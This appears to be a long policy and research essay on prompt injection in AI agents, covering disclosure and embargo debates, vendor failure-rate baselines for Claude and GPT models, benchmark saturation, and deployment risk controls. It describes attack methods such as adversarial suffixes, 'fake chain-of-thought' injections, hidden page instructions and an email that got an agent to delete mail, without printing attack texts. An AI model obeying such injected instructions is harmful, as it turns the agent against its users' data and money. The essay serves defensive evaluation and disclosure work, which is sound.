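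Researchers were more open in 2023, when the systems at risk were mostly chatbots. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes a program that searches for a string of text which, when added to a forbidden request, makes a model comply. The researchers published the work in full, arguing that the method was simple, that similar techniques were already in print, and that any dedicated team would have found it. They thought publication would add little harm at the time because hand-written jailbreaks were already widespread, but they expected the risks to grow as models began to act autonomously.

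The researchers expected the printed examples to stop working because they had told the companies hosting the closed models before publication. They did not know whether anyone could fix the underlying weakness. The warning could help the companies block the strings in the paper, but readers could still use the method to search for new ones.

*ADVERSA* (2026) studies jailbreaks over several turns of conversation. It names the general framings that worked, such as claiming an academic purpose, but withholds the exact prompts because they could help attackers without adding much for researchers. Other researchers can ask the author for the full material. The author did not notify Anthropic, Google or OpenAI before publication, reasoning that the framings were widely known and revealed no new technical vulnerability.

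Both papers rely partly on the idea that a publication adds little to what is already public. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this as a reason to publish and suggest asking what decision one would want the whole field to make. If every researcher counts only their own small addition, nobody has a reason to withhold anything. Adding little to public knowledge is an even weaker reason not to tell vendors. A company may know that academic framings work but lack the particular prompts that work against its current model, and it could use those prompts in training.

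### Full and coordinated disclosure

Under full disclosure, a researcher publishes everything immediately, whether or not a fix exists. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed time. The agreed period of silence is called an embargo. Some people in security prefer never to publish.

One of the clearest disputes over these policies concerned door locks, which also had a weakness with no simple fix. In 2002 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Labs, worked out how a person with a single lock and its key could make the master key to a whole building. Blaze (2003) wrote in *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* that the method usually took fewer than fifty tests of the lock and fewer than ten blank keys, and left no evidence. For some months he shared the details quietly among locksmiths, police and security specialists. He went public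 once he had signs that the method was circulating underground and no longer thought secrecy was possible.

Blaze told building owners that no simple or complete countermeasure existed short of giving up master keys. He also listed partial measures, such as using separate master keys for different departments so that a copied key would open fewer doors. His notice shows that a warning can be useful without a fix if it tells people how to reduce the damage.

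Many locksmiths were furious. In *Keep it secret, stupid!* (2003), Blaze described letters complaining both that everyone already knew the method and that it was too dangerous to publish. He thought the complaints cancelled each other out, and he pointed to Internet postings up to 15 years old that explained how to make master keys as evidence that the method was not a secret among locksmiths. His more serious charge was that locksmiths had known for over half a century and had never warned their customers. Safer designs existed, but they sold poorly because buyers did not know they needed them.

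Schneier (2003), in *Locks and Full Disclosure*, argued against keeping vulnerabilities secret. He acknowledged the argument that the author of SQL Slammer, a worm that had just spread by exploiting a published vulnerability, might never have written it without the public information. He answered that attackers share such knowledge among themselves anyway, and that software vendors had not bothered to fix vulnerabilities until researchers began publishing them routinely. He added that many customers who knew the risk of master keys might have chosen not to use them, even if no safer lock had existed. The argument about vendors is weaker when no fix is available, but the one about customers applies fully to prompt injection, because a company that knows how often an agent fails can decide not to connect it to a mailbox.

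The opposing view is that customers make poor use of such warnings. Sassaman (2003) reported in *Master Key Copying Revealed*, a mailing-list exchange about Blaze's work, that people in physical security generally did not think users were the best judges of the threats they faced. A small business told that its assistant fails in 3% of tests may well not know whether that is alarming. The vendor should therefore publish the rate with an explanation of which uses are dangerous, rather than withhold it, because the vendor has a financial interest in the customer's decision and cannot judge it impartially.

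### What an embargo is for when no patch will end it

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) asked whether people should presume AI systems vulnerable until proven secure, which would make private notice unnecessary. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports two opposing views on embargoes for AI vulnerabilities from a July 2022 workshop of security specialists, AI researchers, lawyers and officials. One participant argued that the lack of a patch made secrecy more desirable, because publication would raise the risk of attack without offering any remedy. Another argued that an embargo is mainly worthwhile because it encourages vendors to produce patches, so when there is no patch, users should hear about the weakness in time to protect themselves. The workshop reached no consensus.

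The disagreement is easier to settle once "fix" is broken down into the things a vendor can do. Musser and colleagues distinguish patching a vulnerability from mitigating it, which means making attacks rarer or less harmful. A vendor that receives working attacks can train the model against them, add a filter, require confirmation before a risky action or withdraw the feature. Each of these takes a limited time, which an embargo can cover. The embargo should end on a fixed date, because keeping it until the weakness is gone would amount to permanent secrecy.

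An embargo also protects only the customers of vendors who know about it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI problems and found that organisations that receive a report do not pass it on by default, so a person who finds a flaw affecting many models has to contact every developer. According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), 36% of 264 AI vendors had no channel for disclosure. During a long embargo, the customers of those vendors remain exposed, and neither they nor the vendors know it.

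Most of the danger in publishing comes from the attack texts. A text that demonstrates a weakness in one product may work on others whose makers were not warned. It may also stay useful to attackers for longer than a software exploit, which becomes less useful as customers install the patch. Retraining can make the text less effective against a vendor's current model, but older models and downloaded copies remain vulnerable. An evaluator can avoid most of this danger by withholding the texts and publishing only how often the attacks succeed.

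Withholding attack texts makes testing harder for defenders, who need fresh attacks. Nasr and colleagues showed that a defence can look much stronger than it is when tested against old public attacks. If every evaluator keeps new attacks private, researchers outside the large companies will have to rely on the old ones. Giving these researchers controlled access to the hidden attacks, or a service that runs the attacks for them, is therefore an important part of a restricted release.

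Another objection is that alarming results from artificial tests can mislead the public. Participants in the 2026 competition knew more about their targets than most real attackers would, so a headline that every model failed could frighten people away from fairly safe uses. Tests can also understate the risk, since OpenAI's automated attacker later broke far more scenarios than human red-teamers did. Publishing the attack success rate with details of what the attackers knew, how many times they tried and which safeguards were in place answers most of this objection.

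Bad publicity could also discourage testing. Participants in the 2022 workshop thought AI vulnerabilities attracted so much attention that companies had strong reasons not to disclose them and might prefer not to look for them. This weakens the argument that publication puts useful pressure on vendors. A company that tests thoroughly and publishes the results can look worse than one that never tests. Independent evaluators reduce this problem by testing many companies' models under the same conditions.

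### Evidence on attacks and fixes

Research on ordinary software is mixed on whether publication increases attacks. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares full disclosure of vulnerabilities with limited disclosure. Under full disclosure, attacks spread faster, reached more of the target population and were more likely to begin soon after the report, but their total volume did not change. The shift towards earlier attacks was stronger when many other vulnerabilities also needed defenders' attention.

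In ordinary software, earlier attacks do more harm because fewer customers have installed the patch. For prompt injection, delaying publication by a month helps only if the vendor uses the time to add safeguards or customers use it to limit what their agents can do. This supports a short embargo for specific work, but gives little support to an open-ended one.

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, estimated how often attackers targeted secret vulnerabilities, published ones without a patch and those with one. On average, the patched vulnerabilities attracted the most attacks. Patching a previously unknown vulnerability caused a spike in attacks, perhaps because the patch showed attackers where to look. Attacks on secret vulnerabilities rose slowly until publication and then fell rapidly.

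The public but unpatched vulnerabilities are the closest match to prompt injection, and they did not attract the most attacks. That counts against the assumption that publishing without a fix must cause a surge in attacks. But each was a specific bug, whereas an attacker can reword a prompt injection indefinitely. Nobody appears to have made comparable counts of prompt injections before and after a publication. Doing so would be difficult because successful attacks can leave no sign in the agent's reply and vendors hold most of the logs.

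Evidence that publication speeds up fixes is even harder to apply to AI systems. Researchers usually measure the time until a vendor releases a patch. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) uses data on vulnerabilities from 2001 to 2003 to plot this time as a survival curve, where each vulnerability "survives" until its patch appears. Prompt injection would survive indefinitely on such a curve, however hard vendors worked on it. A useful study would have to track failure rates and separate the effect of publication from improvements that developers were making anyway.

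In replay tests from 2026, the attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Publication of the competition results cannot explain the drop, because both figures come from the paper that announced them, but a similar drop measured after publication could easily be mistaken for its effect. Part of the difference may also be an artefact, since the collection included attacks written against the older model and none written against the newer one.

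### A procedure for deciding

The evidence is too thin to fix an exact waiting time, but an evaluator can still make the main decisions in a sensible order.

1. Notify every developer whose model failed and send each one the working attacks on its own products. If an attack also works on another company's model, tell that company it is affected, even if the text stays restricted. A government institute or a coordination centre such as CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University, may be able to reach vendors that have no reporting channel.
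2. Set the publication date when giving notice. About a month is a reasonable default, since an AI researcher whom Shevlane and Dafoe interviewed described that as a common delay for software. Extend it only for a specific piece of work with its own deadline, such as a retraining run. If attackers are already using the method, bring the warning forward, as Blaze did.
3. Publish the rates by model and surface, the test conditions and the steps that users can take. Release the harness without attack texts, and describe attack types without reusable wording. Withhold any text that still works on a model in use, including open-weight models, and record a fingerprint of the withheld archive.
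4. Announce a retest date with the results. Three months would match the quarterly updates that Dziemian and colleagues hope to produce. On that date, replay the withheld attacks many times against current models before deciding whether to release any. Even 100 failures in a row leave room for doubt, because an attack that works 3% of the time would produce such a run about once in twenty.

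## Using a baseline to build and judge defences

A developer that knows how often its agent fails, and on which surface, can decide what to work on next and later check whether the work helped. The check is fair only if the tests before and after the work are alike. Anthropic has published failure rates for its browser agent since August 2025, and they have fallen a long way. But the company changed the attacks, the models and the safeguards between publications, so the fall is harder to interpret than it looks.

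### Finding the weakest surface

In July 2026 Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 4.8 and its successor, Opus 5, on three surfaces. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned in writing before acting.

| Surface | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 4.8, safeguards on | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03% | 2.09% | 0.56% | 0.18% |
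| Operating a screen | 7.14% | 5.11% | 0.54% | 0.25% |
| Browser | 31.5% | 0.08% | 3.70% | 0% |

With safeguards on, the browser went from being by far the weakest surface for Opus 4.8 to the strongest, and operating a screen became the weakest. In the coding and screen tests, the only safeguards were the probes that inspect incoming material. They hardly helped on screens, where attackers broke 7 of 14 scenarios without the probes and 8 with them. In the browser, Anthropic combined the probes with a program that blocks dangerous actions, a setup it calls auto mode. The added program may explain much of the difference.

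A team deciding what to work on first should start from the rates with safeguards on, because those are what customers face. The rates without safeguards show how much damage to expect if someone gets around the safeguards. Only large gaps between surfaces are informative, because each test used its own attacks, and attackers had 10 tries per scenario in the browser but 200 on the other surfaces.

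A setting can also help on one surface and hurt on another. Written reasoning lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser. A developer who had tested only coding might have turned reasoning on everywhere as a defence.

Operating a screen had been a weak point for some time. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6, whose system card came out in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards. Those shares correspond to 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios. The July test also had 14 scenarios, and attackers broke only one against Opus 5. The improvement is consistent with Anthropic having concentrated on its weakest area, but it does not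 show that the February figures prompted the work.

### Training on successful attacks

A test also produces working attacks, which a developer can use to train the next model. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the 2026 release announcement for its browser agent, describes a growing library of attacks from automated attackers, outside red-teamers and the monitoring of real use. When a new attack succeeds against a current model, the company adds it to the library, which it uses in developing later models and safeguards. During training, Anthropic plants injections in simulated web content and rewards the model for recognising them and refusing to comply.

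An attack used in training is no longer a fair test, so developers have to hold some attacks back and choose them carefully. Suppose red-teamers find 100 working attacks that are all variations on ten ideas. If the developer trains on 50 chosen at random and tests on the other 50, nearly every idea will appear in both halves, and the model can pass by learning those ten ideas. If the developer trains on every variation of five ideas and tests on the other five, the result shows whether the training carries over to new kinds of attack. Anthropic did not train its models on the 129 environments in the July browser test, so the models could not have memorised the scenarios, but the test could still have included attacks like those in the library.

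OpenAI generates attacks automatically with GPT-Red, a model it built to attack other models. It argues that people cannot write attacks in the volume and variety that this kind of training needs. Starting with GPT-5.3, OpenAI trained each production model against successively stronger predecessors of GPT-Red. The finished GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tried, including GPT-5.5, and OpenAI used it to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. The company keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it sells so that attackers cannot use it.

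GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, failed a sixth as often on OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections as the company's best production model from four months earlier. OpenAI reports that the model scored above 97% on several benchmarks of indirect attacks, covering developer tools and browsing.

One kind of attack can be followed from discovery to retraining. An early version of GPT-Red found a new class of direct attack that OpenAI calls "fake chain-of-thought", after the written reasoning that models produce. It succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gives only that upper limit, but if the true rate is close to 10%, the attack still works far more often than the 0.05% average for GPT-Red's direct attacks, even though OpenAI has known about it for several releases.

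Developers can also lower a failure rate by making the agent less useful. An assistant that ignores everything in an email is hard to hijack, but it cannot arrange the meeting the email proposes when the user asks it to. OpenAI therefore tested GPT-5.6's general abilities and its tendency to refuse legitimate requests, and found no loss in ability. For a safeguard that blocks actions, the equivalent check is to measure the share of harmless actions it blocks.

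### The browser agent from August 2025 to September 2026

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced a trial of the browser agent for 1,000 subscribers in August 2025. The company had tested the agent on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios, letting it take most steps without the user's approval. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one case, an email posing as a message from the user's employer asked for emails to be deleted, and the agent deleted them without checking with the user.

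Anthropic also tested four types of attack specific to browsers, including instructions hidden in invisible form fields or in a tab's title. The new safeguards cut the success rate on this set from 35.7% to zero. They still let through about one attack in nine in the wider test, so blocking every attack in a few known categories was a poor guide to overall security.

The August announcement also set a loose target of getting the rates "much closer to zero" before Anthropic made the agent more widely available. Anthropic named no rate, attacker or number of tries, so nobody can say exactly when it met the target. A usable target would specify all three, along with the safeguards in place. For example, a developer might aim for an attacker with 15 tries to succeed in under 1% of cases on each surface, using attacks that were not in the model's training data.

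In November 2025 Anthropic switched to an adaptive attacker that combined many known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. It tested four models alone, with the original safeguards and with improved ones. Using the same attacker throughout separated the effect of the model from the effect of the safeguards. Without safeguards, Sonnet 4.5 and the older Sonnet 4 both failed 13.8% of the time. The original safeguards had halved the failure rate in August, but against the new attacker they only lowered Opus 4.5's rate from 8.0% to 7.6%. The improved safeguards lowered it to 1.4%, and they cut the rate by at least 80% for every model.

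Anthropic then opened the agent to all subscribers on its Max plan. The 129-scenario test followed in July 2026, with attacks by professional red-teamers. By the time of the full release, the newest models resisted every attack in the pilot-era test without probes or action-blocking, so Anthropic retired that test. The company also tested the older Opus 4.5 against the newer attacks. In September, Anthropic published results from a revised test with 110 scenarios.

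| Published | Test | Model | No safeguards | Strongest safeguards tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 test cases | Pilot version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Adaptive attacker, 100 tries per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| July 2026 | 129 scenarios, 10 tries each | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| July 2026 | 129 scenarios, 10 tries each | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| July 2026 | 129 scenarios, 10 tries each | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |
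| July 2026 | 129 scenarios, 10 tries each | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| Full release, 2026 | Red-teamers' attacks that reached the model | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% (those of November 2025) |
| Full release, 2026 | Red-teamers' attacks that reached the model | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
| September 2026 | 110 scenarios, 10 tries each | Fable 5 | 6.04% | 0.09% |
| September 2026 | 110 scenarios, 10 tries each | Opus 5 | 2.09% | 0% |
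| September 2026 | 110 scenarios, 10 tries each | Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 0% |
| September 2026 | 110 scenarios, 10 tries each | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |

The failure rates with safeguards of 11.2%, 1.4% and zero do not form a single downward trend, because they do not all come from the same test. With the safeguards of November 2025, Opus 4.5 failed 1.4% of the time on one test and 16.7% on the other. No fixed factor converts results from one test to the other, since the newer attacks roughly doubled the model's failure rate without safeguards but multiplied its rate with safeguards by twelve.

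The November 2025 safeguards cut Opus 4.5's failure rate by more than 80% against that month's attacker, but by only about 5% against the newer attacks. The most likely explanation is that the probes detected the known techniques in the November test but missed the ones the red-teamers wrote later. Anthropic also had Opus 4.5 reason in writing in the second test but not in the first, which could account for part of the increase in failures, given how reasoning affected Opus 4.8 in the browser. The company replaced the grading program too, but the new one produces fewer false alarms and so should have lowered the failure rate.

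The evidence for real progress comes from comparisons within a single test. On the same newer attacks, the success rate against the model without safeguards fell from 17.6% for Opus 4.5 to 3.8% for Opus 5. With the safeguards in use at the time of each model, it fell from 16.7% to zero. Both the models and the safeguards improved a great deal in less than a year, at least against attacks of that kind.

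A defence that works well around one model may also do less for another, so a developer cannot assume that a reduction measured on one model will hold for the next. Probes cut the stronger coding attacker's success rate by 80% against Opus 5, but Anthropic found that they cut it by only 19% against Sonnet 5 with reasoning, from 19.47% to 15.76%. Perhaps Sonnet 5 already resists the more obvious injections that probes are good at catching, which would leave mostly attacks that get past both the model and the probes.

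### Spotting regressions between releases

Repeating a baseline test can also show that a new release is easier to attack than an old one, as may be the case with Opus 4.8. In the browser, 31.5% of attempts against it succeeded in the July test, compared with 17.6% of the attacks that reached Opus 4.5 in the results published with the full release. The two tests appear closely related, since Opus 5 scored 3.70% on one and 3.8% on the other. If so, browser attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against Opus 4.8 as against a model from the previous year.

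The choice of attacks may have made Opus 4.8 look worse than it was. Anthropic says the attacks in the 110-scenario test were first developed against Opus 4.7. If the same is true of the July test, its attacks would tend to work best on Opus 4.8, the next model. This would exaggerate both the rise from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8 and the fall from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Developers can reduce this bias by collecting attacks against several models, including the newest.

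Safeguards can hide large differences between models. In the July browser test, Mythos 5 was about 32 times as easy to hijack as Sonnet 5 without safeguards, but both had a hijack rate of zero with auto mode on. A company that tracked only the rate with safeguards on would not have known how heavily Mythos 5 depended on them.

Anthropic hands flagged requests to older models, which can bring back weaknesses that an upgrade had reduced. In the September browser test, 29 of 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. Opus 4.8 answered in 11% of attempts, and about 17% of those succeeded, accounting for 20 of the 29 successes. When Fable 5.1 answered, about 0.9% succeeded. The comparison is imperfect because the filters do not pick requests at random, but most of the successful attempts came through an older model that a customer might think the upgrade had replaced. A test of Fable 5.1 alone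 would have missed them. Anthropic is now working on how its filters interact.

Retesting also corrects earlier mistakes. The wrong reasoning setting that Gray Swan found in the July coding runs had also affected the screen test. With reasoning properly switched off, the rate for Opus 5 rose from 0.39% to 3.57%. The handovers are unlikely to explain the rise, because the rate with reasoning on fell from 0.54% to 0.18% over the same period.

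Later in September, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in its system card. The same card reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models tested, and that it was more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. A model can therefore do as well as its predecessor on prompt injection and still do worse in a related area. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model's card again has a section on prompt injection. Customers of Fable 5.2 will learn more from those results than from Fable 5.1's rates, which are a poor guide to a different model with different safeguards.

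### When a benchmark stops being useful

A benchmark is saturated when the systems it tests score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Anthropic retired the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark when it released Sonnet 5. The company explained that Claude models had been at or near the top score for several releases, so ART could not distinguish one from the next or usefully compare them with other companies' models. The replacement, the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, covers more varied scenarios, includes agents that operate a screen, and shows differences after fewer attempts.

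OpenAI still reports a saturated test. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card for an August update, gives results for known injections that arrive through connectors, which link ChatGPT to a user's other services. All four models listed scored between 0.998 and 1.000, where 1 is perfect. The test shows that the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol resists known attacks, but it gives customers almost no basis for choosing between the models. The card also reports harder tests for other kinds of unsafe output, which OpenAI had introduced because the older ones were becoming saturated.

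Whether a test is saturated also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. OpenAI described its indirect benchmarks as saturated once GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 97%. The July version of the model had a similar score on the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, resisting 96.9% of single attempts. But an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 20.0% of the time, so the model still had plenty of room to improve. Before retiring a benchmark, developers can check whether scores differ again when attackers get more tries.

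A saturated test can still detect regressions. If a model that should resist every old attack suddenly fails 5% of the time, something has gone wrong in training or in the product's settings. Developers can keep running the old test to catch such problems and use a harder one to measure progress.

When a developer changes benchmarks, it should run at least one model on both. Anthropic did this in September, when it adopted a stronger attacker as its main coding test but also published results from the old one. The original and enlarged versions of the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark can be compared in a similar way. Fable 5's 15-try rate rose from 2.8%, as The Decoder reported, to 6.5%, and Opus 5's rose by about the same proportion. This suggests the new version was similarly harder for both models, though two models are too few to establish how to convert scores between versions.

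Keeping the old results also makes it harder for a company to drop a test because its models did badly. Anthropic had little such reason to retire ART, since its models had nearly perfect scores on it. A company that replaced a benchmark after a poor result would deserve more suspicion, especially if it did not publish that result.

### Whether baselines cause improvement

Baselines help developers direct their work, but it is harder to show that publishing one makes models more secure. The Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark allows a rough test because Gray Swan built it with two government institutes and several AI developers. If a shared baseline were enough to improve security, the developers who had access to it should have made similar progress.

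They did not. According to Anthropic, an attacker's chance of success within 15 tries fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 20.8% to 20.0%, a difference too small to mean much on a benchmark of 28 scenarios. The other versions of GPT-5.6 did worse, at 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. The rate for Meta's Muse Spark, the most robust model from outside Anthropic, was 16.5%.

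OpenAI was working on the problem and trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as some of its largest runs for refining a model after initial training. Results on its own tests improved sharply over the same period. The simplest reading is that training made GPT-5.6 much better at resisting GPT-Red's attacks but helped less against attacks people had written for Gray Swan. GPT-Red's training also covered indirect attacks, so a difference between direct and indirect injection cannot fully explain the gap.

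Other explanations remain possible. OpenAI had been training against GPT-Red's forerunners since GPT-5.3, so GPT-5.5 may already have had much of the benefit. A comparison of the last two releases would miss that. Anthropic may also have had an advantage on this benchmark. It trains its models on attacks from outside red-teamers and works closely with Gray Swan, so they may have learned from attacks similar to those in the test. This would be a mild form of training to the test, in which a model improves more on the benchmark than in real use.

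The enlarged benchmark provides some evidence against that suspicion, because Claude models kept their lead after about 670 attacks were added. In the September results, the attack success rate within 15 tries was 1.0% for Fable 5.1, 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most others. But the new attacks came from the same organiser's competitions, so they are not fully independent of the old ones.

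A company can measure a weakness without publishing the result. Anthropic's attack library and OpenAI's work with GPT-Red both relied on private data, and either company could have done the same work without publishing any rates. Publication could add pressure from customers and rivals, but so could a high-profile attack or a large contract that depends on security.

Evaluators could separate these effects by publishing results for some surfaces and holding back others for a few months. If models improved equally on both, general progress would be the better explanation. If they improved mainly on the published surfaces, publication probably made a difference, although developers might also have shifted effort away from the others. Evaluators would have to withhold the unpublished results from developers too, leaving them unaware of weaknesses in products already on sale.

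## Deciding whether to deploy with the weakness open

A company that waits for a complete fix to prompt injection may never deploy an agent that reads outside text. If it deploys without one, it should do so through risk acceptance, a recorded decision by a named person to operate with a known, unfixed weakness. Governments already use this procedure for ordinary computer systems. It suits prompt injection fairly well because it is based on the assumption that some risk always remains.

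### Who decides, and on what evidence

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote its 2018 *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* for federal agencies. Under the framework, a senior manager called the authorising official decides whether the risk of running a system is acceptable. Other staff can gather evidence and give advice, but the official cannot delegate this decision. NIST's separate framework for AI likewise makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about deployment risk.

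This rule matters for AI agents because the people who know the failure rate best are often the engineers who want to release the product. A manager who would be accountable for a leaked customer file has more reason to ask what the agent can access.

Besides accepting a risk, a company can mitigate, transfer or avoid it, according to NIST's *Manage*, part of the agency's playbook for AI risk. A company can avoid the risk by doing the job without AI, which NIST asks organisations to consider. It can transfer some of the risk through insurance, though a payout does not make leaked data private again. Mitigation never removes prompt injection entirely, so every company that deploys an exposed agent accepts some risk, even if it doesn't document that decision.

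The official in NIST's process decides from a package of documents that includes a description of the system's protections, a report on how well they performed in tests, and a plan with dates for correcting known deficiencies. For an AI agent, the test report should give failure rates for the relevant attack surface, along with the attacker, number of tries and safeguards used in the test. Nobody can set a date for removing prompt injection, but the plan can set dates for withdrawing a permission or retesting against a stronger attacker.

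A customer has to make its own decision even if the vendor has already accepted the risk of selling the product. NIST describes such a decision for agencies that use a system another organisation runs. An agency official reviews the provider's evidence, considers how old it is and whether the agency's own setup differs, and can ask for more protections or add them. A company buying an AI agent can review the vendor's system card in the same way, but the card won't cover the company's own mailbox or payment system.

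### What a failure rate leaves out

In a hypothetical case, a wholesaler's agent reads 1,000,000 web pages a month to research products, and 1 page in 10,000 is hostile, so the agent meets 100 hostile pages a month. On Gray Swan's benchmark, a single attack attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5. At those rates, attackers would compromise the agent about three times a month if it ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and about once every five months if it ran on Claude Opus 5.

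The agent would meet 1,200 hostile pages in a year. Even at the lower rate, if each page had an independent 0.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one compromise would be about 91%. The official's decision should therefore depend heavily on what a compromised agent could do. The table gives three versions of the wholesaler's agent, with an invented loss per compromise for each.

| What the agent can do | Loss per compromise | Average monthly loss at 3.1% | Average monthly loss at 0.2% |
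|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise products for staff | $50 | $155 | $10 |
| Also search customer files and open links | $20,000 | $62,000 | $4,000 |
| Also place orders with no spending limit | $500,000 | $1,550,000 | $100,000 |

Choosing the more robust model cuts the average loss to about a fifteenth. Removing access to customer files and the ability to place orders cuts it to a ten-thousandth. In this example, the less robust model with little access is far less risky than the more robust model with broad access. The average can also understate the risk to a company that could not survive a single $500,000 loss, even if such losses are rare.

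The share of hostile pages is hard to estimate. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed injections on about 11,700 pages among 1.2 billion web addresses, or roughly 1 in 100,000. At that rate, the wholesaler's agent would be compromised about once every three months with the weaker model and about once every four years with the stronger one.

The true share could be higher. trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026) explains that the search started from 3,963 known phrases, so it could miss disguised attacks and attacks in other languages. The researchers call their count a lower bound. But about half of the injections they found were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page, and an agent that receives only the page's text would never read those.

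In a similar search, Google found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to the company's account quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. At that pace, their number would triple in a year. Most of the injections looked like pranks or experiments by individual site owners and did not use advanced methods, so benchmark rates may overstate how often today's hostile pages would succeed. Google says its data leaves out most social media.

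A web average is also a poor guide to the risk from a targeted attack. If an attacker keeps emailing one employee's assistant, the company needs the success rate over many tries and an estimate of how soon someone would notice. Even on the open web, compromises may be clustered in time. If an attacker copies one effective text onto a thousand pages, the agent could go months without a compromise and then be compromised dozens of times in a day.

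### The advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks

The most cautious official guidance is in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the document with five partner agencies, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency and the United Kingdom's NCSC, and they released it on 30 April 2026.

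The agencies treat prompt injection as a weakness that agents inherit from language models. In their example, an attacker hides instructions in a phishing email that cause an agent monitoring the inbox to download malware. They recommend filters for injected instructions, but say only that controls on incoming text can "partially mitigate" many common risks.

In one of their scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker later compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action.

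The low-risk rule makes more sense as a starting point than as a permanent limit, because the agencies want organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and widen an agent's access gradually. The same guidance recommends human approval for high-stakes actions and temporary credentials for high-impact ones, which would be of little use if agents did only low-risk work. A strict reading would also exclude most email assistants, since mailboxes usually hold sensitive material. The agencies warn, however, that it is nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably with current evaluation methods, so a low failure rate alone is a poor reason to widen its access.

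### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

In its March 2026 account of agent design, OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker facing social engineering, and recommends building the controls that a human in the same position would have. The comparison is useful, but it understates the danger of repeated attacks, because text that hijacks one copy of a model will often hijack the others, while human workers may not all fall for the same story. The wholesaler therefore needs to limit total spending across all copies of its agent, as well as spending on each order.

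**Least privilege** means giving an agent only the access that its task requires. The wholesaler could let the agent spend up to $2,000 a day with approved suppliers. If the payment system enforces the cap, the agent cannot spend more than that, however often attackers succeed, but staff must place larger or unusual orders themselves and keep the permissions up to date. The agencies give the example of a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the user who asked. Narrowing its access protects the other employees, but the assistant can no longer find a time that suits ten people without asking each of them.

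**Keeping private data, untrusted text and outward communication apart** protects against data theft. To steal a customer file through an injection, an attacker needs an agent that can read the file, reads the attacker's text and can send information out. OpenAI similarly looks for a "source", through which an attacker can influence the agent, and a "sink", an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The wholesaler could use one agent for the web and another for customer files, and pass nothing between them automatically.

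Outward communication is easy to overlook, because opening a link can send out data hidden in the web address. Separation also rules out some useful work. For example, neither agent could check a customer's past orders against a supplier's website and email the customer a suggestion. Separation does not prevent sabotage either, because an agent that cannot send data may still be able to delete it.

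**Confirmation before irreversible actions** lets a person stop an attack that has already fooled the model. OpenAI's Safe Url feature is designed to detect when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the transfer and looks for another way to do the task. The agencies add that designers or operators must decide which actions need approval, because if the agent decided, injected text could cause it to skip approval. The approval request should also show the real recipient and contents, because a hijacked agent might describe the action misleadingly.

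Confirmation takes time and attention. If the wholesaler's staff had to approve 200 orders a day, they would probably start approving them without reading. Requiring approval only for orders from new suppliers or above a certain price would keep the number manageable, but smaller frauds could get through. The agent also could not finish orders overnight if they needed approval.

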